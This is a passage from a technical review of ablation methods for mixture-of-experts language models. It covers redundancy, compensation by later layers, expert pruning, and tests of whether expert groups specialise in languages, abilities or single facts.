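Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at once. Either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the related case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. A researcher can look for a preempted component by removing the main one and testing the others again. Overdetermination is harder to find because no single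 removal indicates where to look.

Mueller cautions that researchers had not yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. When several components push towards the same answer, their effects often add up, so removing one component can reveal its effect. But effects that add on one scale can look redundant on another. Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, with even odds between them until each of two experts adds 4 to the log-odds of the correct one. The loss is 0.0003 nats with both experts, 0.018 with one and 0.693 with neither. Each removal lowers the log-odds by 4, whether or not the other expert is present, so the interaction is zero on that scale. On the loss scale the interaction is 0.66, because removing one expert raises the loss by only about 0.018 while removing both raises it by 0.69. A researcher looking for hidden contributions should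 therefore record the model's token scores as well as its loss.

Testing every combination is impractical, since a layer with 64 experts has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. Mueller suggests searching for groups step by step, using more varied inputs, and activating components where they are normally inactive. Restoring components also helps. In the example, when both A and B have been removed, putting either one back lowers the loss by 1, which shows that each can do the job.

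Some pruning methods now estimate interactions directly. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) scores pairs of experts within a layer as well as single experts, and reports that the pair scores largely determine which experts the method keeps and improve the selection. The method doesn't account for interactions between experts in different layers.

### Repair by later layers

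The component that compensates for a removal may be in a later layer. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a language model with seven billion parameters and no experts. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. They compared how much the layer directly raised the score of the model's preferred next word with how far the score fell when they removed the layer's contribution and let later layers respond.

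If nothing compensated for the removal, the score should have dropped by at least the layer's direct contribution. It usually dropped by less. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution, so the effect was named after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads. Some late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the preferred word, and they lowered it less after the removal. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, a layer that directly contributed 1 to the score would seem to contribute only 0.3 when removed.

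The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so its ability to compensate did not come from dropout. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a small ablation effect as evidence that a component is unimportant. One remedy is to remove the component while holding the later layers at their original outputs, then let those layers respond and measure again. The difference between the two results shows how much the later layers changed the outcome, for better or worse.

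Later layers can also undo a contribution when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between neighbouring contributions. Along some directions, the next layer cancelled the previous layer's contribution almost completely. An expert's output along those directions could be large and still make little difference, because removing it would also remove the next layer's correction.

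When Engmann and colleagues removed a layer's whole contribution, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the missing vector. This correction was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. They note that a removal this large puts the model in a state it never encounters in normal use, and that nobody has tested whether mixture-of-experts models correct for removals in the same way. No later layer can repair or cancel what the last layer adds, which could explain OLMoE's sensitivity at layer 15, its last layer, but these experiments can't confirm that.

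### Shared and routed experts

Some researchers treat sensitivity to removal as a sign that a model has little redundancy. To test DeepSeekMoE this way, Dai and colleagues masked a share of the highest-scoring routed experts for each token and let the router choose from the rest. Loss rose more in DeepSeekMoE than in a model of an earlier design that had the same loss when intact, and they concluded that DeepSeekMoE's routed experts were harder to replace.

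This is a reasonable conclusion about the experts as they are, although, as with shuffled routers, a little training might have made the replacements adequate. It doesn't show that the experts have separate functions, since they could all be irreplaceable for the same tasks.

Removing a shared expert usually does far more damage than removing a routed one. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, zeroed experts one at a time in a small model with two shared and 64 routed experts, six of the routed ones active per token. Zeroing a shared expert raised perplexity substantially more at all three training stages tested. Part of this difference arises because a routed expert handles only about 9% of tokens on average, while a shared expert handles all of them. If removing either kind did the same damage per token processed, removing the shared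 expert would still do about 11 times as much damage overall. A fairer comparison would divide the damage by the number of tokens each expert processed.

They also replaced the router's choices with random ones, one layer at a time. In early and middle layers, this harmed the model with shared experts much less than it harmed a matching model without them. Their other measurements suggest that this was because the shared experts supplied most of the layer's output, so the choice of routed experts could change it only slightly. The result therefore doesn't show that the routed experts were near-copies of one another, since very different experts could also have had little influence.

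Neither kind of expert is of much use alone. Li, Wang and colleagues ran Qwen1.5-MoE with only some of its active experts and measured how often the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely words:

| Experts used | Correct answer in top ten |
|---|---|
| Top-ranked routed expert only | 0.00 |
| Shared expert only | 0.03 |
| Shared and second-ranked | 0.04 |
| Shared and top-ranked | 0.82 |
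| Shared and top two | 0.83 |
| Shared and top four (normal) | 0.85 |

In the model with the shared expert and the top-ranked routed expert, removing the shared expert lowers the score by 0.82 and removing the routed expert lowers it by 0.79. Removing both can't lower it by more than 0.82, so the interaction is −0.79 or lower. Each expert depends on the other, which is the opposite of the case in which A and B can replace each other. Li, Wang and colleagues interpret the result as a division of labour in which the shared expert does basic processing and the routed experts refine it. But removing either expert has almost the same effect, so the scores show that the experts depend on each other, not which task each performs.

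They also argue that shared experts and greater depth make Qwen1.5-MoE more robust than OLMoE, which has 16 layers and no shared expert. For each of five kinds of fact, they blocked the ten experts that the router used most. OLMoE's score fell further than Qwen's on four of the five. The exception was capital cities, where Qwen fell from 0.71 to 0.40 and OLMoE from 1.0 to 0.76. (Their abstract gives OLMoE's drop as 76%, but it is 24%.) The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that the shared expert is responsible. The study also had no control in which ten random experts were blocked.

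### What expert pruning implies

Engmann and colleagues argue that pruning methods succeed in highly redundant models because almost any choice of experts would do, not because the statistics identify dispensable ones. Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs*, give evidence that this does not hold for all models. They pruned Mixtral, which has only eight experts per layer and uses two at a time, and compared many ways of choosing which experts to delete with choosing at random. One of the best methods was to delete the experts with the smallest activations. In the table, "one-shot" means they chose all the experts at the start, and "in rounds" means they deleted one expert per layer, measured again and repeated. Neither involved retraining. The intact model had a perplexity of 7.44.

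| Experts deleted | Random, one-shot | Random, in rounds | Smallest activations, one-shot | Smallest activations, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 11.25 | 7.94 | 7.95 | 7.90 |
| 25% | 12.74 | 10.98 | 8.56 | 8.53 |
| 50% | 17.08 | 15.85 | 14.74 | 10.44 |
| 75% | 36.92 | 32.73 | 30.59 | 17.39 |

Removing a quarter of the experts raised the loss by about 0.14 nats when they were chosen by activation size, and by 0.39 or 0.54 when they were chosen at random. Mixtral has fewer experts than the audited models, so fewer can compensate for those removed, which may explain some of the disagreement. The two studies also measure different things. Deleting an expert that the router selects for 1% of tokens can raise the average loss only a little, even if the expert matters a lot for those tokens. Frequency of use could therefore predict total damage well but be useless for comparing two experts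 that are both active on the same token, which is the only comparison in the audit.

The first row of the table shows how much random controls can vary. Deleting 12.5% of the experts takes a single round, so the two random columns should describe the same procedure, yet one gave a perplexity of 11.25 and the other 7.94. The difference presumably comes from which experts were drawn. Jaiswal and colleagues report that deleting certain single experts damages Mixtral abruptly, so a draw that includes one of these would perform very badly, while a lucky draw can match the best method. A random control needs many draws, and researchers should report their spread as well as their average.

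At higher rates of deletion, measuring again between rounds greatly reduced the damage. With half the experts deleted, perplexity was 10.44 with repeated measurement and 14.74 without it. Interactions between experts would produce this effect. If A and B can replace each other and both look unimportant at the start, one-shot pruning may delete both. Once A is gone, B receives more of A's tokens, and a second measurement can show that deleting B would now do more damage.

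Deleting one expert at a time can be a sound method even though finding no effect doesn't show that the expert did nothing. *How Many Experts Are Enough?* (2025) describes a training procedure that adds experts gradually and removes a recently added one if masking it doesn't raise the loss. Whether that expert was idle or duplicated another doesn't matter for choosing the model's size. *Guided by the Experts* (2025) proves a stronger result for a simplified model trained to imitate a known mixture of experts. Under its assumptions, deleting experts step by step according to the loss leaves exactly those that have learned the original mixture's features, but no such guarantee exists for large language models.

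A rarely used expert isn't necessarily redundant, although *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) labels the experts with the least total routing weight "redundant". *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a handful of "super experts" whose deletion made Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 produce repetitive text and lose their ability to reason. The super experts were largely the same across different kinds of input text. Some are rarely used, so deleting the least-used experts in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) sometimes removed a super expert, which in one case was the 24th least used. Two of the Qwen models in that study collapsed when half their experts were deleted, so the researchers repeated the deletion but kept the super experts and removed the same number of others instead.

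The score that Lasby and colleagues use for pruning gives some protection against this problem. As *Prune, Don't Merge* explains, it averages the size of an expert's contribution only over the set Xⱼ of tokens that the router sends to it:

Sⱼ = average of gⱼ(x)‖Eⱼ(x)‖ over x in Xⱼ

Rare use therefore doesn't lower an expert's score. Engmann and colleagues tested activation size and gate weight separately but not this product, so their audit doesn't directly assess the method.

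The choice of what to remove can matter even more inside experts. Zhou and colleagues removed a quarter of the neurons in the routed experts of every layer. Qwen3's scores on two coding tests and one mathematics test fell to 0.61% or less when they chose the neurons at random, but stayed between 80.6% and 95.0% when they removed those that their importance score ranked lowest. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) reports that in some experts nearly 40% of the internal channels carry negligible information, while in others the useful information is spread more evenly. Removing a whole expert can therefore show that the model needs it without showing how much of it the model needs.

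A fall in test scores after pruning can also overstate what the model has lost. When Jaiswal and colleagues deleted 37.5% of Mixtral's experts in one step, its score on MMLU fell from 60% to 14%. That is below chance, which suggests that the model was failing to answer in the required form, as with the Standing Committee removals. In models they pruned in rounds with brief retraining, adding a few worked examples to the prompt recovered much of the lost performance on several tests. The examples didn't change the models' weights, so much of the knowledge and reasoning that the tests required must have survived the pruning.

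## Testing whether the damage is selective

To show that a model needs a group of experts specifically for one task, researchers have to compare how much removing the group harms that task with how much it harms others. In a preregistered test on a large mixture-of-experts model, only one of six groups clearly passed this comparison. In two other models, removing about 20 experts often made the model lose one particular fact while it still answered most other questions as before.

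### From one removal to a table

Before removing anything, the researcher chooses the group of components and the task it should serve. Someone who tried many groups and picked the most selective one would find an apparent specialist by luck. Even small details of the choice can matter. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) examined two versions of a small transformer that predicts steps in formal proofs. They listed the ten most important attention heads in each version. The lists overlapped heavily when they used a fixed rule to break ties between heads with equal scores, but much less when they broke ties at random.

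The researcher then removes the group and measures the damage on every task. Let D(F, t) be the rise in loss on task t after removing group F. Random groups of the same size provide the baseline. Salomone and colleagues call a group F modular for its target task A if it meets two conditions:

D(F, A) > μ + 2σ

D(F, t) ≤ D(F, A) / 3 for every other task t

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the damage that random groups do to task A. An invented example, in nats, shows what the results might look like:

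| Group removed | Arabic text | Spanish text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic group | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Spanish group | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Code group | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Random groups, μ + 2σ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The Arabic and Spanish groups meet both conditions. The code group does not, because removing it harms code far more than removing random groups does, but harms Spanish nearly as much. If only code had been measured, the group would have been mistaken for a code module.

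Zhou and colleagues measured only the on-target cells of such a table. In six models, they zeroed the 10% of neurons inside the routed experts that scored as most important for one kind of text, then tested the matching ability. Removing the code neurons cut the scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in every model. Removing a random 10% lowered no score by more than 15.86 points. Targeted removal did more damage than random removal in 94 of 96 comparisons, so these neurons matter for the matching tasks. But Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether the models without code neurons could still do mathematics or answer questions in Chinese.

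Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, filled in a complete table, though for models without experts. They used 46 tasks in four domains and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they picked out the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They then gave the model a different task and replaced those neurons' activations with the ones they would have on a nearly identical problem with a different answer. This produced 46 × 45 = 2,070 pairs of tasks. The average falls in accuracy were:

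| Source of the neurons | Fall on other tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Every domain would pass a one-third rule applied to these averages. This is a weaker test than applying the rule to the worst off-target task, because an average can hide a few badly affected tasks. Some tasks within a domain are also very similar, such as adding two numbers written in digits and in words, and seven of the nine physical tasks share a prompt template. Even so, the separation is large, and Han and colleagues report similar results from replacing the activations with zeros or averages.

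### How the measurements can mislead

Accuracy can understate damage when a model starts close to a perfect score. If a removal lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 on two tasks, accuracy falls by 2.9 points on a task where the model starts at 98.2%, and by 24.4 points on a task where it starts at 59.9%. The one-third rule would count this as selective damage to the second task, although the removal affected both equally on the log-odds scale. Han and colleagues reduced this problem by using tasks on which the models started at similar levels, with domain averages between 81% and 85%.

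Scores also have a floor. Once accuracy reaches zero, or the level of guessing on a multiple-choice test, further damage doesn't show.

A double dissociation gives some protection against these effects. If removing one group harms Arabic more than Spanish and removing another harms Spanish more than Arabic, the results can't both be explained by one task simply being more fragile. This check isn't available for every pair of tasks. Sheng and Fu removed components that their models used for proofs combining several rules but not for single-rule proofs. Accuracy fell on the combined proofs and stayed mostly intact on the single-rule ones. A removal with the opposite effect would be hard to find, because a combined proof includes the single steps. The combined proofs may also be more fragile, so it would be especially useful here to remove random components and measure accuracy on both kinds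 of proof.

Accuracy can rise after a removal for reasons unrelated to ability. Qwen1.5 scored 14.6% on a medical test with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe", because it answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions. After Zhou and colleagues removed neurons important for medical multiple-choice questions, it scored 46.4%. The altered model mostly answered "yes" or "no", and always answering "yes" would have scored 55.2%. The removal had changed which answers the model usually gave, so the higher score isn't evidence of better medical knowledge.

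The format of a task can affect the result as much as its subject. On C-Eval, a multiple-choice exam in Chinese, Qwen3.5 scored 84.4% when intact. Removing neurons important for writing Chinese lowered its score to 76.8%, while removing those important for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered it to 37.4%. Part of what looks like a Chinese module may therefore serve to choose among answer options.

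*What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) compares ways of replacing deleted experts, and its results show how much an average can depend on which tests go into it. With half of OLMoE's experts deleted, one method beat a constant replacement by 5.15 points on six tests whose answer options change with each question, but by only 0.04 points on three tests with fixed options.

Repeated testing also raises the risk of a false positive. If damage from random groups follows a normal distribution and a researcher estimates μ and σ from ten groups, a new random group will exceed μ + 2σ about 4% of the time. If the researcher tests six groups with no special role, at least one will exceed that threshold about a quarter of the time. Scoring each group with several metrics on several collections of text makes a false positive more likely still, unless the researcher decides in advance which result will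 count.

### Six groups of experts in Command A+

Salomone and colleagues ran the full test on Command A+, an open model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters. For each token, the model uses 8 of the 128 routed experts in a layer, plus a shared expert. They recorded which experts the router used on labelled texts. For each of three languages and three abilities, they chose the 16 experts whose use was most concentrated on that kind of text. They registered the six groups and fixed the one-third ratio before removing any experts.

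They removed each group by masking its router scores, so other experts took its place. For comparison, they masked about ten random groups of 16. They measured damage to the languages on Wikipedia articles, which had played no part in choosing the groups, and damage to the abilities by the loss on correct solutions. They applied two rules. The point rule, which they had registered, uses the measured effects as they stand. The interval rule allows for sampling error by using 95% confidence intervals, and requires the upper limit of the worst off-target effect to be below a third of the lower limit of the on-target effect. The effects in nats were:

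| Group | On-target effect (95% interval) | Random groups, μ + 2σ | Worst off-target effect | Off-target ÷ on-target | Point rule | Interval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73–1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43, English | 0.24 | pass | pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23–1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43, Arabic | 0.33 | pass | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59–0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37, English | 0.59 | fail | fail |
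| Mathematics | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08, general | 0.22 | pass | fail |
| Code | 0.49 (0.39–0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17, mathematics | 0.35 | fail | fail |
| General | 0.10 (0.05–0.16) | 0.19 | not given | not given | fail | fail |

The Arabic group is the clearest case. Removing it raised the loss on Arabic by 1.80 nats, which took perplexity from 8.2 to 49. The limit for random groups was 0.64 nats, so the effect is too large to be explained by the number of experts removed. The largest off-target effect was 0.43 nats on English. This is below 0.60 nats, a third of the effect on Arabic, but it is still substantial because it raises perplexity on English by about 54%.

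The Spanish group passed the point rule by only 0.002 nats. It fails the interval rule because a third of its lower limit of 1.23 is 0.41, less than the 0.43 nats of damage to Arabic. Salomone and colleagues had also tested it on another text collection, FLoRes-200, where it was clearly selective. When they repeated the main test with the model's weights stored at higher precision, the Spanish group failed the point rule by 0.015 nats. The Arabic result hardly changed, at 1.81 nats.

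Salomone and colleagues conclude that modularity in this model "mostly dissolves" under careful testing. They base this on the interval rule, but three of the six groups passed the rule they had registered. The interval rule is stricter than necessary because it assumes the least favourable value for both effects at once. An interval for the difference between the off-target effect and a third of the on-target effect would be a more direct test. Mathematics has the lowest ratio in the table but fails the interval rule because its effects are small compared with their uncertainty.

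The count also depends on setting the limit at one third. The point rule would pass Arabic and mathematics with a limit of a quarter, and Spanish and code as well with a limit of a half.

Some of the off-target damage may not reflect any link between the abilities. Removing the Spanish group raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43 nats, but removing 16 random experts could raise it by up to 0.64. The damage to Arabic therefore doesn't show that the Spanish and Arabic groups share a function. The two groups have only 2 of their 16 experts in common.

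The one-third rule compares effects across tasks, but some tasks are much more easily disturbed by any removal than others. The limit for random groups is eight times as high on Arabic as on code. If we divide each effect by the random limit for the same task, the code group's on-target effect is about 6.1 and its worst off-target effect is about 1.1. The group narrowly failed the rule without this rescaling and passes easily with it, though other ways of rescaling are possible.

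The table also contains double dissociations between groups that fail the interval rule. Removing the mathematics group raised the loss on mathematics by 0.37 nats and on code by at most 0.08, while removing the code group raised the loss on code by 0.49 and on mathematics by 0.17. The same pattern holds for Arabic and Spanish. The results fit partial specialisation better than no specialisation. Clean separation is rare in this model, but removing most of the groups damages their own task considerably more than the others.

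Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates because its script and vocabulary make it easy for the router to recognise. Chinese also has a distinctive script and vocabulary, yet removing the Chinese group did more than half as much damage to English as to Chinese. They acknowledge that they can't explain which languages separate from a single success.

Two features of the design could affect all six results. The off-target tests stayed within each family of tasks, so the Arabic group was tested on other languages but not on mathematics or code. Each group also appears to be a list of 16 expert numbers masked in every layer, because the two experts shared by the Arabic and Spanish groups are identified only as 30 and 86, without a layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection with expert 30 in another. If the same numbers were masked in every layer, each group probably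 includes many experts unrelated to its task, and groups chosen separately in each layer might be more selective.

The random groups match the chosen groups in size but not in how much the router uses them. The router sends far more Arabic text to the Arabic group than to a typical random group, so masking the Arabic group changes more of the computation on Arabic. Random groups with the same total gate weight on Arabic would be a stronger control, because they would show whether the chosen experts do something the rest can't, apart from being used more.

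### How mathematics and code change with the metric

Salomone and colleagues also scored the abilities by the accuracy of the model's answers and by its loss on the wording of the problems. The measures gave conflicting results for mathematics and code.

Removing the mathematics group lowered accuracy by 16 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and by 11 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. The off-target damage is about two-thirds of the on-target damage, so the group is not selective by this measure. It does pass the point rule when damage is measured by the loss on correct solutions. Salomone and colleagues propose that mathematics shares its reasoning machinery with other subjects. A model has to reason to answer an exam question, but it may need much less reasoning to assign a probability to a short answer it is given.

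Selective damage is plausible, but the accuracy results are too imprecise to support it strongly. The evaluation used only 25 of the MATH-500 problems, so a fall of 16 points means four problems. The fall on MMLU-Pro is about nine questions out of 80. With samples this small, the true effect on mathematics could be several times the effect on MMLU-Pro, or smaller.

The model solved as many of 60 programming problems without the code group of experts as with it. But removing the group raised the loss on the wording of the problems by 1.29 nats, the largest such rise for any ability, and raised the loss on mathematics problems by 0.62 nats, nearly half as much. These experts therefore help the model predict text about code, although the model might not need them to write working programs. Salomone and colleagues caution that 60 problems are too few to rule out a small effect on accuracy.

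Both measures have drawbacks. The loss on a problem's wording reflects how well the model predicts a question that it would normally only read. Accuracy is closer to what users care about, but it doesn't reflect damage that leaves the final answer unchanged. Researchers who make claims about "the code experts" should therefore specify whether they mean reading code, predicting a known solution or writing a working program.

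### The shared core and the controls

Some routed experts in Command A+ are heavily used on every kind of text. Salomone and colleagues call them the shared core, which is separate from the model's shared expert. Masking up to 32 of the most widely used ones lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro by only about 11 points, with no sudden collapse as more were masked. Removing the 16 mathematics experts had lowered it by the same amount. Heavy use across subjects was therefore a poor sign of an expert's importance on this test. Salomone and colleagues attribute this to redundancy.

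The Command A+ result differs sharply from the Standing Committee experiment, where removing a few busy experts from a single layer badly damaged the model. Some of the difference may be because the router in Command A+ could choose substitutes for the masked experts, whereas the Standing Committee experiment gave more weight to the experts that remained. The Command A+ result also comes from one exam with 80 questions, and measuring loss might have shown more damage.

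A test that most groups fail needs a positive control, a case where specialisation is known to exist and the test should find it. Salomone and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, for which *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* had found that no expert was specialised both for languages other than English and for mathematics or medicine. An expert counted as specialised if the share of tokens the router sent to it was at least 30 percentage points higher in the text of interest than in general English text.

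The positive control, Qwen3, reproduced this separation in routing. The overlap between two lists of experts, calculated as in the Standing Committee study, averaged 0.60 for pairs of languages and 0.19 for a language and a task, compared with 0.49 and 0.40 in Command A+. But Salomone and colleagues give no ablation results for Qwen3, so the control shows that their method can detect separate routing, not that a truly specialised group would pass the ablation test. The Arabic result shows that a group can pass, but nobody knew beforehand whether that group was specialised.

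There was also no negative control, meaning a case without specialisation that should fail the test. The researchers could easily add one by assigning each random group a target task at random and testing it against both conditions. The share of groups that passed would estimate how often the test identifies modules that don't exist.

### Experts that one fact depends on

In their study of factual knowledge, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn looked for experts that help a model recall a particular fact, which is much narrower than an ability. They compared languages, because a model often answers the same question correctly in some and wrongly in others. For example, it may correctly name the species that first made stone tools when asked in English but not when asked in Bengali. If the model uses certain experts more whenever it answers correctly, those experts may help it recall the fact.

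They asked two models 783 questions, each translated into 12 to 42 languages. GLM-4.5-Air has 5,760 routed experts and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. GLM answered 482 of the questions correctly in some languages but not in others. For each of these questions, they recorded every expert's average gate weight in each language, then compared the weights in languages where the answer was right with those where it was wrong.

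Bandarkar and colleagues took several steps to remove experts with more general roles. They ignored the first and last few layers, where routing depends heavily on the language, excluded experts that were among the busiest on many questions, and subtracted each expert's usual weight in each language. They then kept an expert only if its weights were higher in the successful languages according to a rank test (p ≤ 0.05) and the difference between the medians exceeded a set threshold. They selected at most 25 experts per question, with an average of 20.4 across 381 questions in GLM and 16.7 across 325 in Qwen3.

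Finally, they masked all the experts selected for a question and asked it again in every language. They also tried masking the experts selected for a different question, and random sets of the same size from the same range of layers.

| Experts removed | GLM: right answers that became wrong | GLM: wrong answers that became right | Qwen3: right answers that became wrong | Qwen3: wrong answers that became right |
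|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for this question | 48.0% | 3.9% | 35.5% | 3.4% |
| Selected for another question | 7.3% | 3.8% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Random set of the same size | 5.0% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 3.2% |

Removing about 20 experts, or 0.35% of the total, made GLM lose nearly half of its correct answers. It could no longer answer 69 of the 381 questions correctly in any language. The same happened in Qwen3 for 38 of 325 questions.

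### What the two baselines exclude

The results for random sets rule out the explanation that losing any 20 experts would break the model. The results for experts selected for another question rule out the explanation that the method found experts that help with short factual questions in general. If it had, removing one question's experts would have harmed the answers to other questions just as much, but it did only slightly more damage than removing random experts. This off-target effect is 15% of the on-target effect in GLM and 21% in Qwen3. Both are well below one third, though each is an average over other questions and not the worst case.

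Neither baseline accounts for how heavily the model uses the experts on a given question. An average expert in GLM has a gate weight of 1/128, or about 0.008. The experts selected for a question had weights at least 0.01 higher in the successful languages than in the others, so the model was using them heavily on that question. It would have made little use of most experts in a random set, or in a set selected for another question. A stronger baseline would remove experts that the model uses just as heavily on the question, but no more in the successful languages than in the others.

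The routing records covered the model's answers as well as the questions, so the recorded text included the right answer only in languages where the model succeeded. Some of the selected experts might therefore help to write the name "Homo habilis" without helping to recall what the species did. Asking other questions with the same answer would test this. Bandarkar and colleagues say only that the experts are important for retrieving the fact, and leave open whether they store it.

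Differences between languages don't explain the whole effect. Bandarkar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 11 English wordings of each question in one of the three datasets. They found experts for fewer questions, because answers were more consistent across wordings than across languages. Removing those experts still made 34.5% of GLM's right answers wrong, compared with 50.1% for the experts found through translation. For Qwen3, the figures were 18.2% and 34.5%.

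The changes from wrong to right are harder to interpret. Bandarkar and colleagues put ordinary variation between runs at 1–2%, so rates of 3–4% suggest that removing experts sometimes helps. They think the model reached the answer by another route after they blocked its usual one. If so, some answers that stayed correct may also have depended on the removed experts until others took over, in which case 48.0% would understate how often the selected experts normally matter.

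However, the rates are almost the same whichever experts are removed, which also fits a simpler explanation, that any disturbance tips some nearly tied answers one way or the other. Removing random sets turned about 190 of GLM's 3,789 right answers wrong and about 260 of its roughly 6,800 wrong answers right, so accuracy rose slightly. Much of the 5.0% in the random baseline may reflect unstable answers rather than lost knowledge.

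Making the selected experts more active didn't help the model in languages where it had failed. The experts often seem necessary for the answer, but they probably need information from earlier layers that is missing when the model fails.

### Broad abilities and single facts

The two studies remove very different fractions of their models' experts. Each group in Command A+ contains 16 of 128 experts, or one in eight, while the sets in GLM contain about one in 280. A large group is more likely to include experts that other tasks depend on, so some of the difference in selectivity may come from size alone. The tests also detect different things, because forgetting a single name would barely change the average loss over whole articles.

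The result for facts is narrow in scope because the questions were obscure and the method works only when the model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Removing the selected experts had much less effect on questions the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. The model may be able to recall well-known facts in so many ways that no small set of experts is essential. The experts that mattered were spread across many layers, and most of those selected for one question weren't selected for any other.

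The lack of clean separation in Command A+ may also be specific to removing whole experts. Han and colleagues found that language and three kinds of reasoning separated well in models without experts when they chose 0.1% of the neurons individually. A single expert can hold neurons that matter for different subjects, so an ability could depend on a fairly distinct set of neurons even if researchers can't remove any group of whole experts without damaging other abilities. Filling in a complete table for both neurons and whole experts in the same mixture-of-experts model would test this directly, but nobody has done so yet.

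## Ablation in models trained to have separable parts

Most of the expert groups that Salomone and colleagues tested in Command A+ were not selective. That result means more if the same kind of test finds separate functions in models trained to have them. Salomone and colleagues cite one such model, the Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, as a case of clean modularity. Ablations of this model and similar ones showed less clean separation, partly because separating experts' training data or labels does not necessarily separate their functions.

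### Tasks whose true division is known

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, built artificial tasks out of rules, so they knew exactly which cases needed which computation. In the simplest tasks, each case consists of two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the index c of a rule. The correct answer is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

where each rule has its own coefficients. The modular networks had as many modules as there were rules, so a perfectly specialised network would use one module per rule.

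In the ordinary modular network, the gate received both the numbers and the rule, and had to learn to ignore the numbers. In a second version, the gate received only the rule. In a third, the researchers set the gate by hand so that it always selected the module for the current rule. They compared all three with a single-module network.

The network with the hand-set gate is a good place to check what ablation would report, because its division of labour is perfect by design. Suppose that it has learned every rule exactly, and that x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Zeroing the module for rule r makes the answer 0 whenever that rule applies. The mean squared error on rule r rises from 0 to α_r² + β_r², and no other rule is affected. If the gate instead passes those cases to the module for rule s, which goes on applying its own rule, the error is

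(α_r − α_s)² + (β_r − β_s)²

Masking can miss a real division of labour when the separate jobs are similar. For the rules 2x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ + 0.9x₂, zeroing the first module gives an error of 5, while substituting the second gives 0.01. The two modules never do each other's work, yet masking would suggest that either module could be removed with little loss.

Learned gates often divided the work less well. In one example from Mittal and colleagues, one module was never active and another handled two rules. Removing that second module would hurt performance on both rules, so it would fail a selectivity test for either one, even though no other module handles either rule. The ordinary modular networks only slightly outperformed the single-module network. Specialisation improved performance a lot when a task had many rules, but not when it had few, so a good score is weak evidence that the modules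 have specialised.

The unused module also shows that building separate modules doesn't guarantee separate functions. Béna and Goodman similarly found in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that networks with highly modular wiring could show little or no specialisation. Their sub-networks were still connected to each other, which could have blurred the division. But the modules in the simplest networks of Mittal and colleagues compute their outputs independently, so removing the connections doesn't guarantee specialisation either.

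### Separate data for each expert

Another approach is to train each expert on different data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that several organisations can extend without sharing their texts. Each organisation starts with the same public model and copies its feed-forward layers to make a new expert. It trains this expert on its own texts alongside the original feed-forward layers, keeping those layers and the attention frozen. It also trains the expert's row of the router, which starts as the average embedding of a sample of the organisation's documents. The full model combines all the experts and their rows, and deleting an expert's row removes that expert.

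DEMix, a 2022 design, also trained its experts on text from different domains. Shi and colleagues say that DEMix and later methods like it need joint training on all the data, which FlexOlmo avoids.

An organisation's texts affect only its own expert and router row, so removing both removes the influence of those texts. The training procedure guarantees this, so no ablation experiment is needed to confirm it. An optional step weakens the guarantee slightly. Organisations can pick out public documents that resemble their own, which the developers then use to tune the whole router. The other experts' rows then depend slightly on that choice, so strict removal would also require repeating the tuning without those documents.

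The guarantee applies to data rather than abilities. General web text includes some mathematics, so removing the mathematics expert may leave some mathematical ability. An expert can also matter outside its own subject. On some benchmarks, no single private dataset improved on the public model, but combining several experts did. Removing one expert from such a combination could lower the score even if adding it alone to the public model would not raise it. Researchers would still need to measure how much removing the mathematics expert harms performance on mathematics and on other tasks before claiming that it has a mathematical function. An expert trained on a random mixture of all the private texts would be a useful control.

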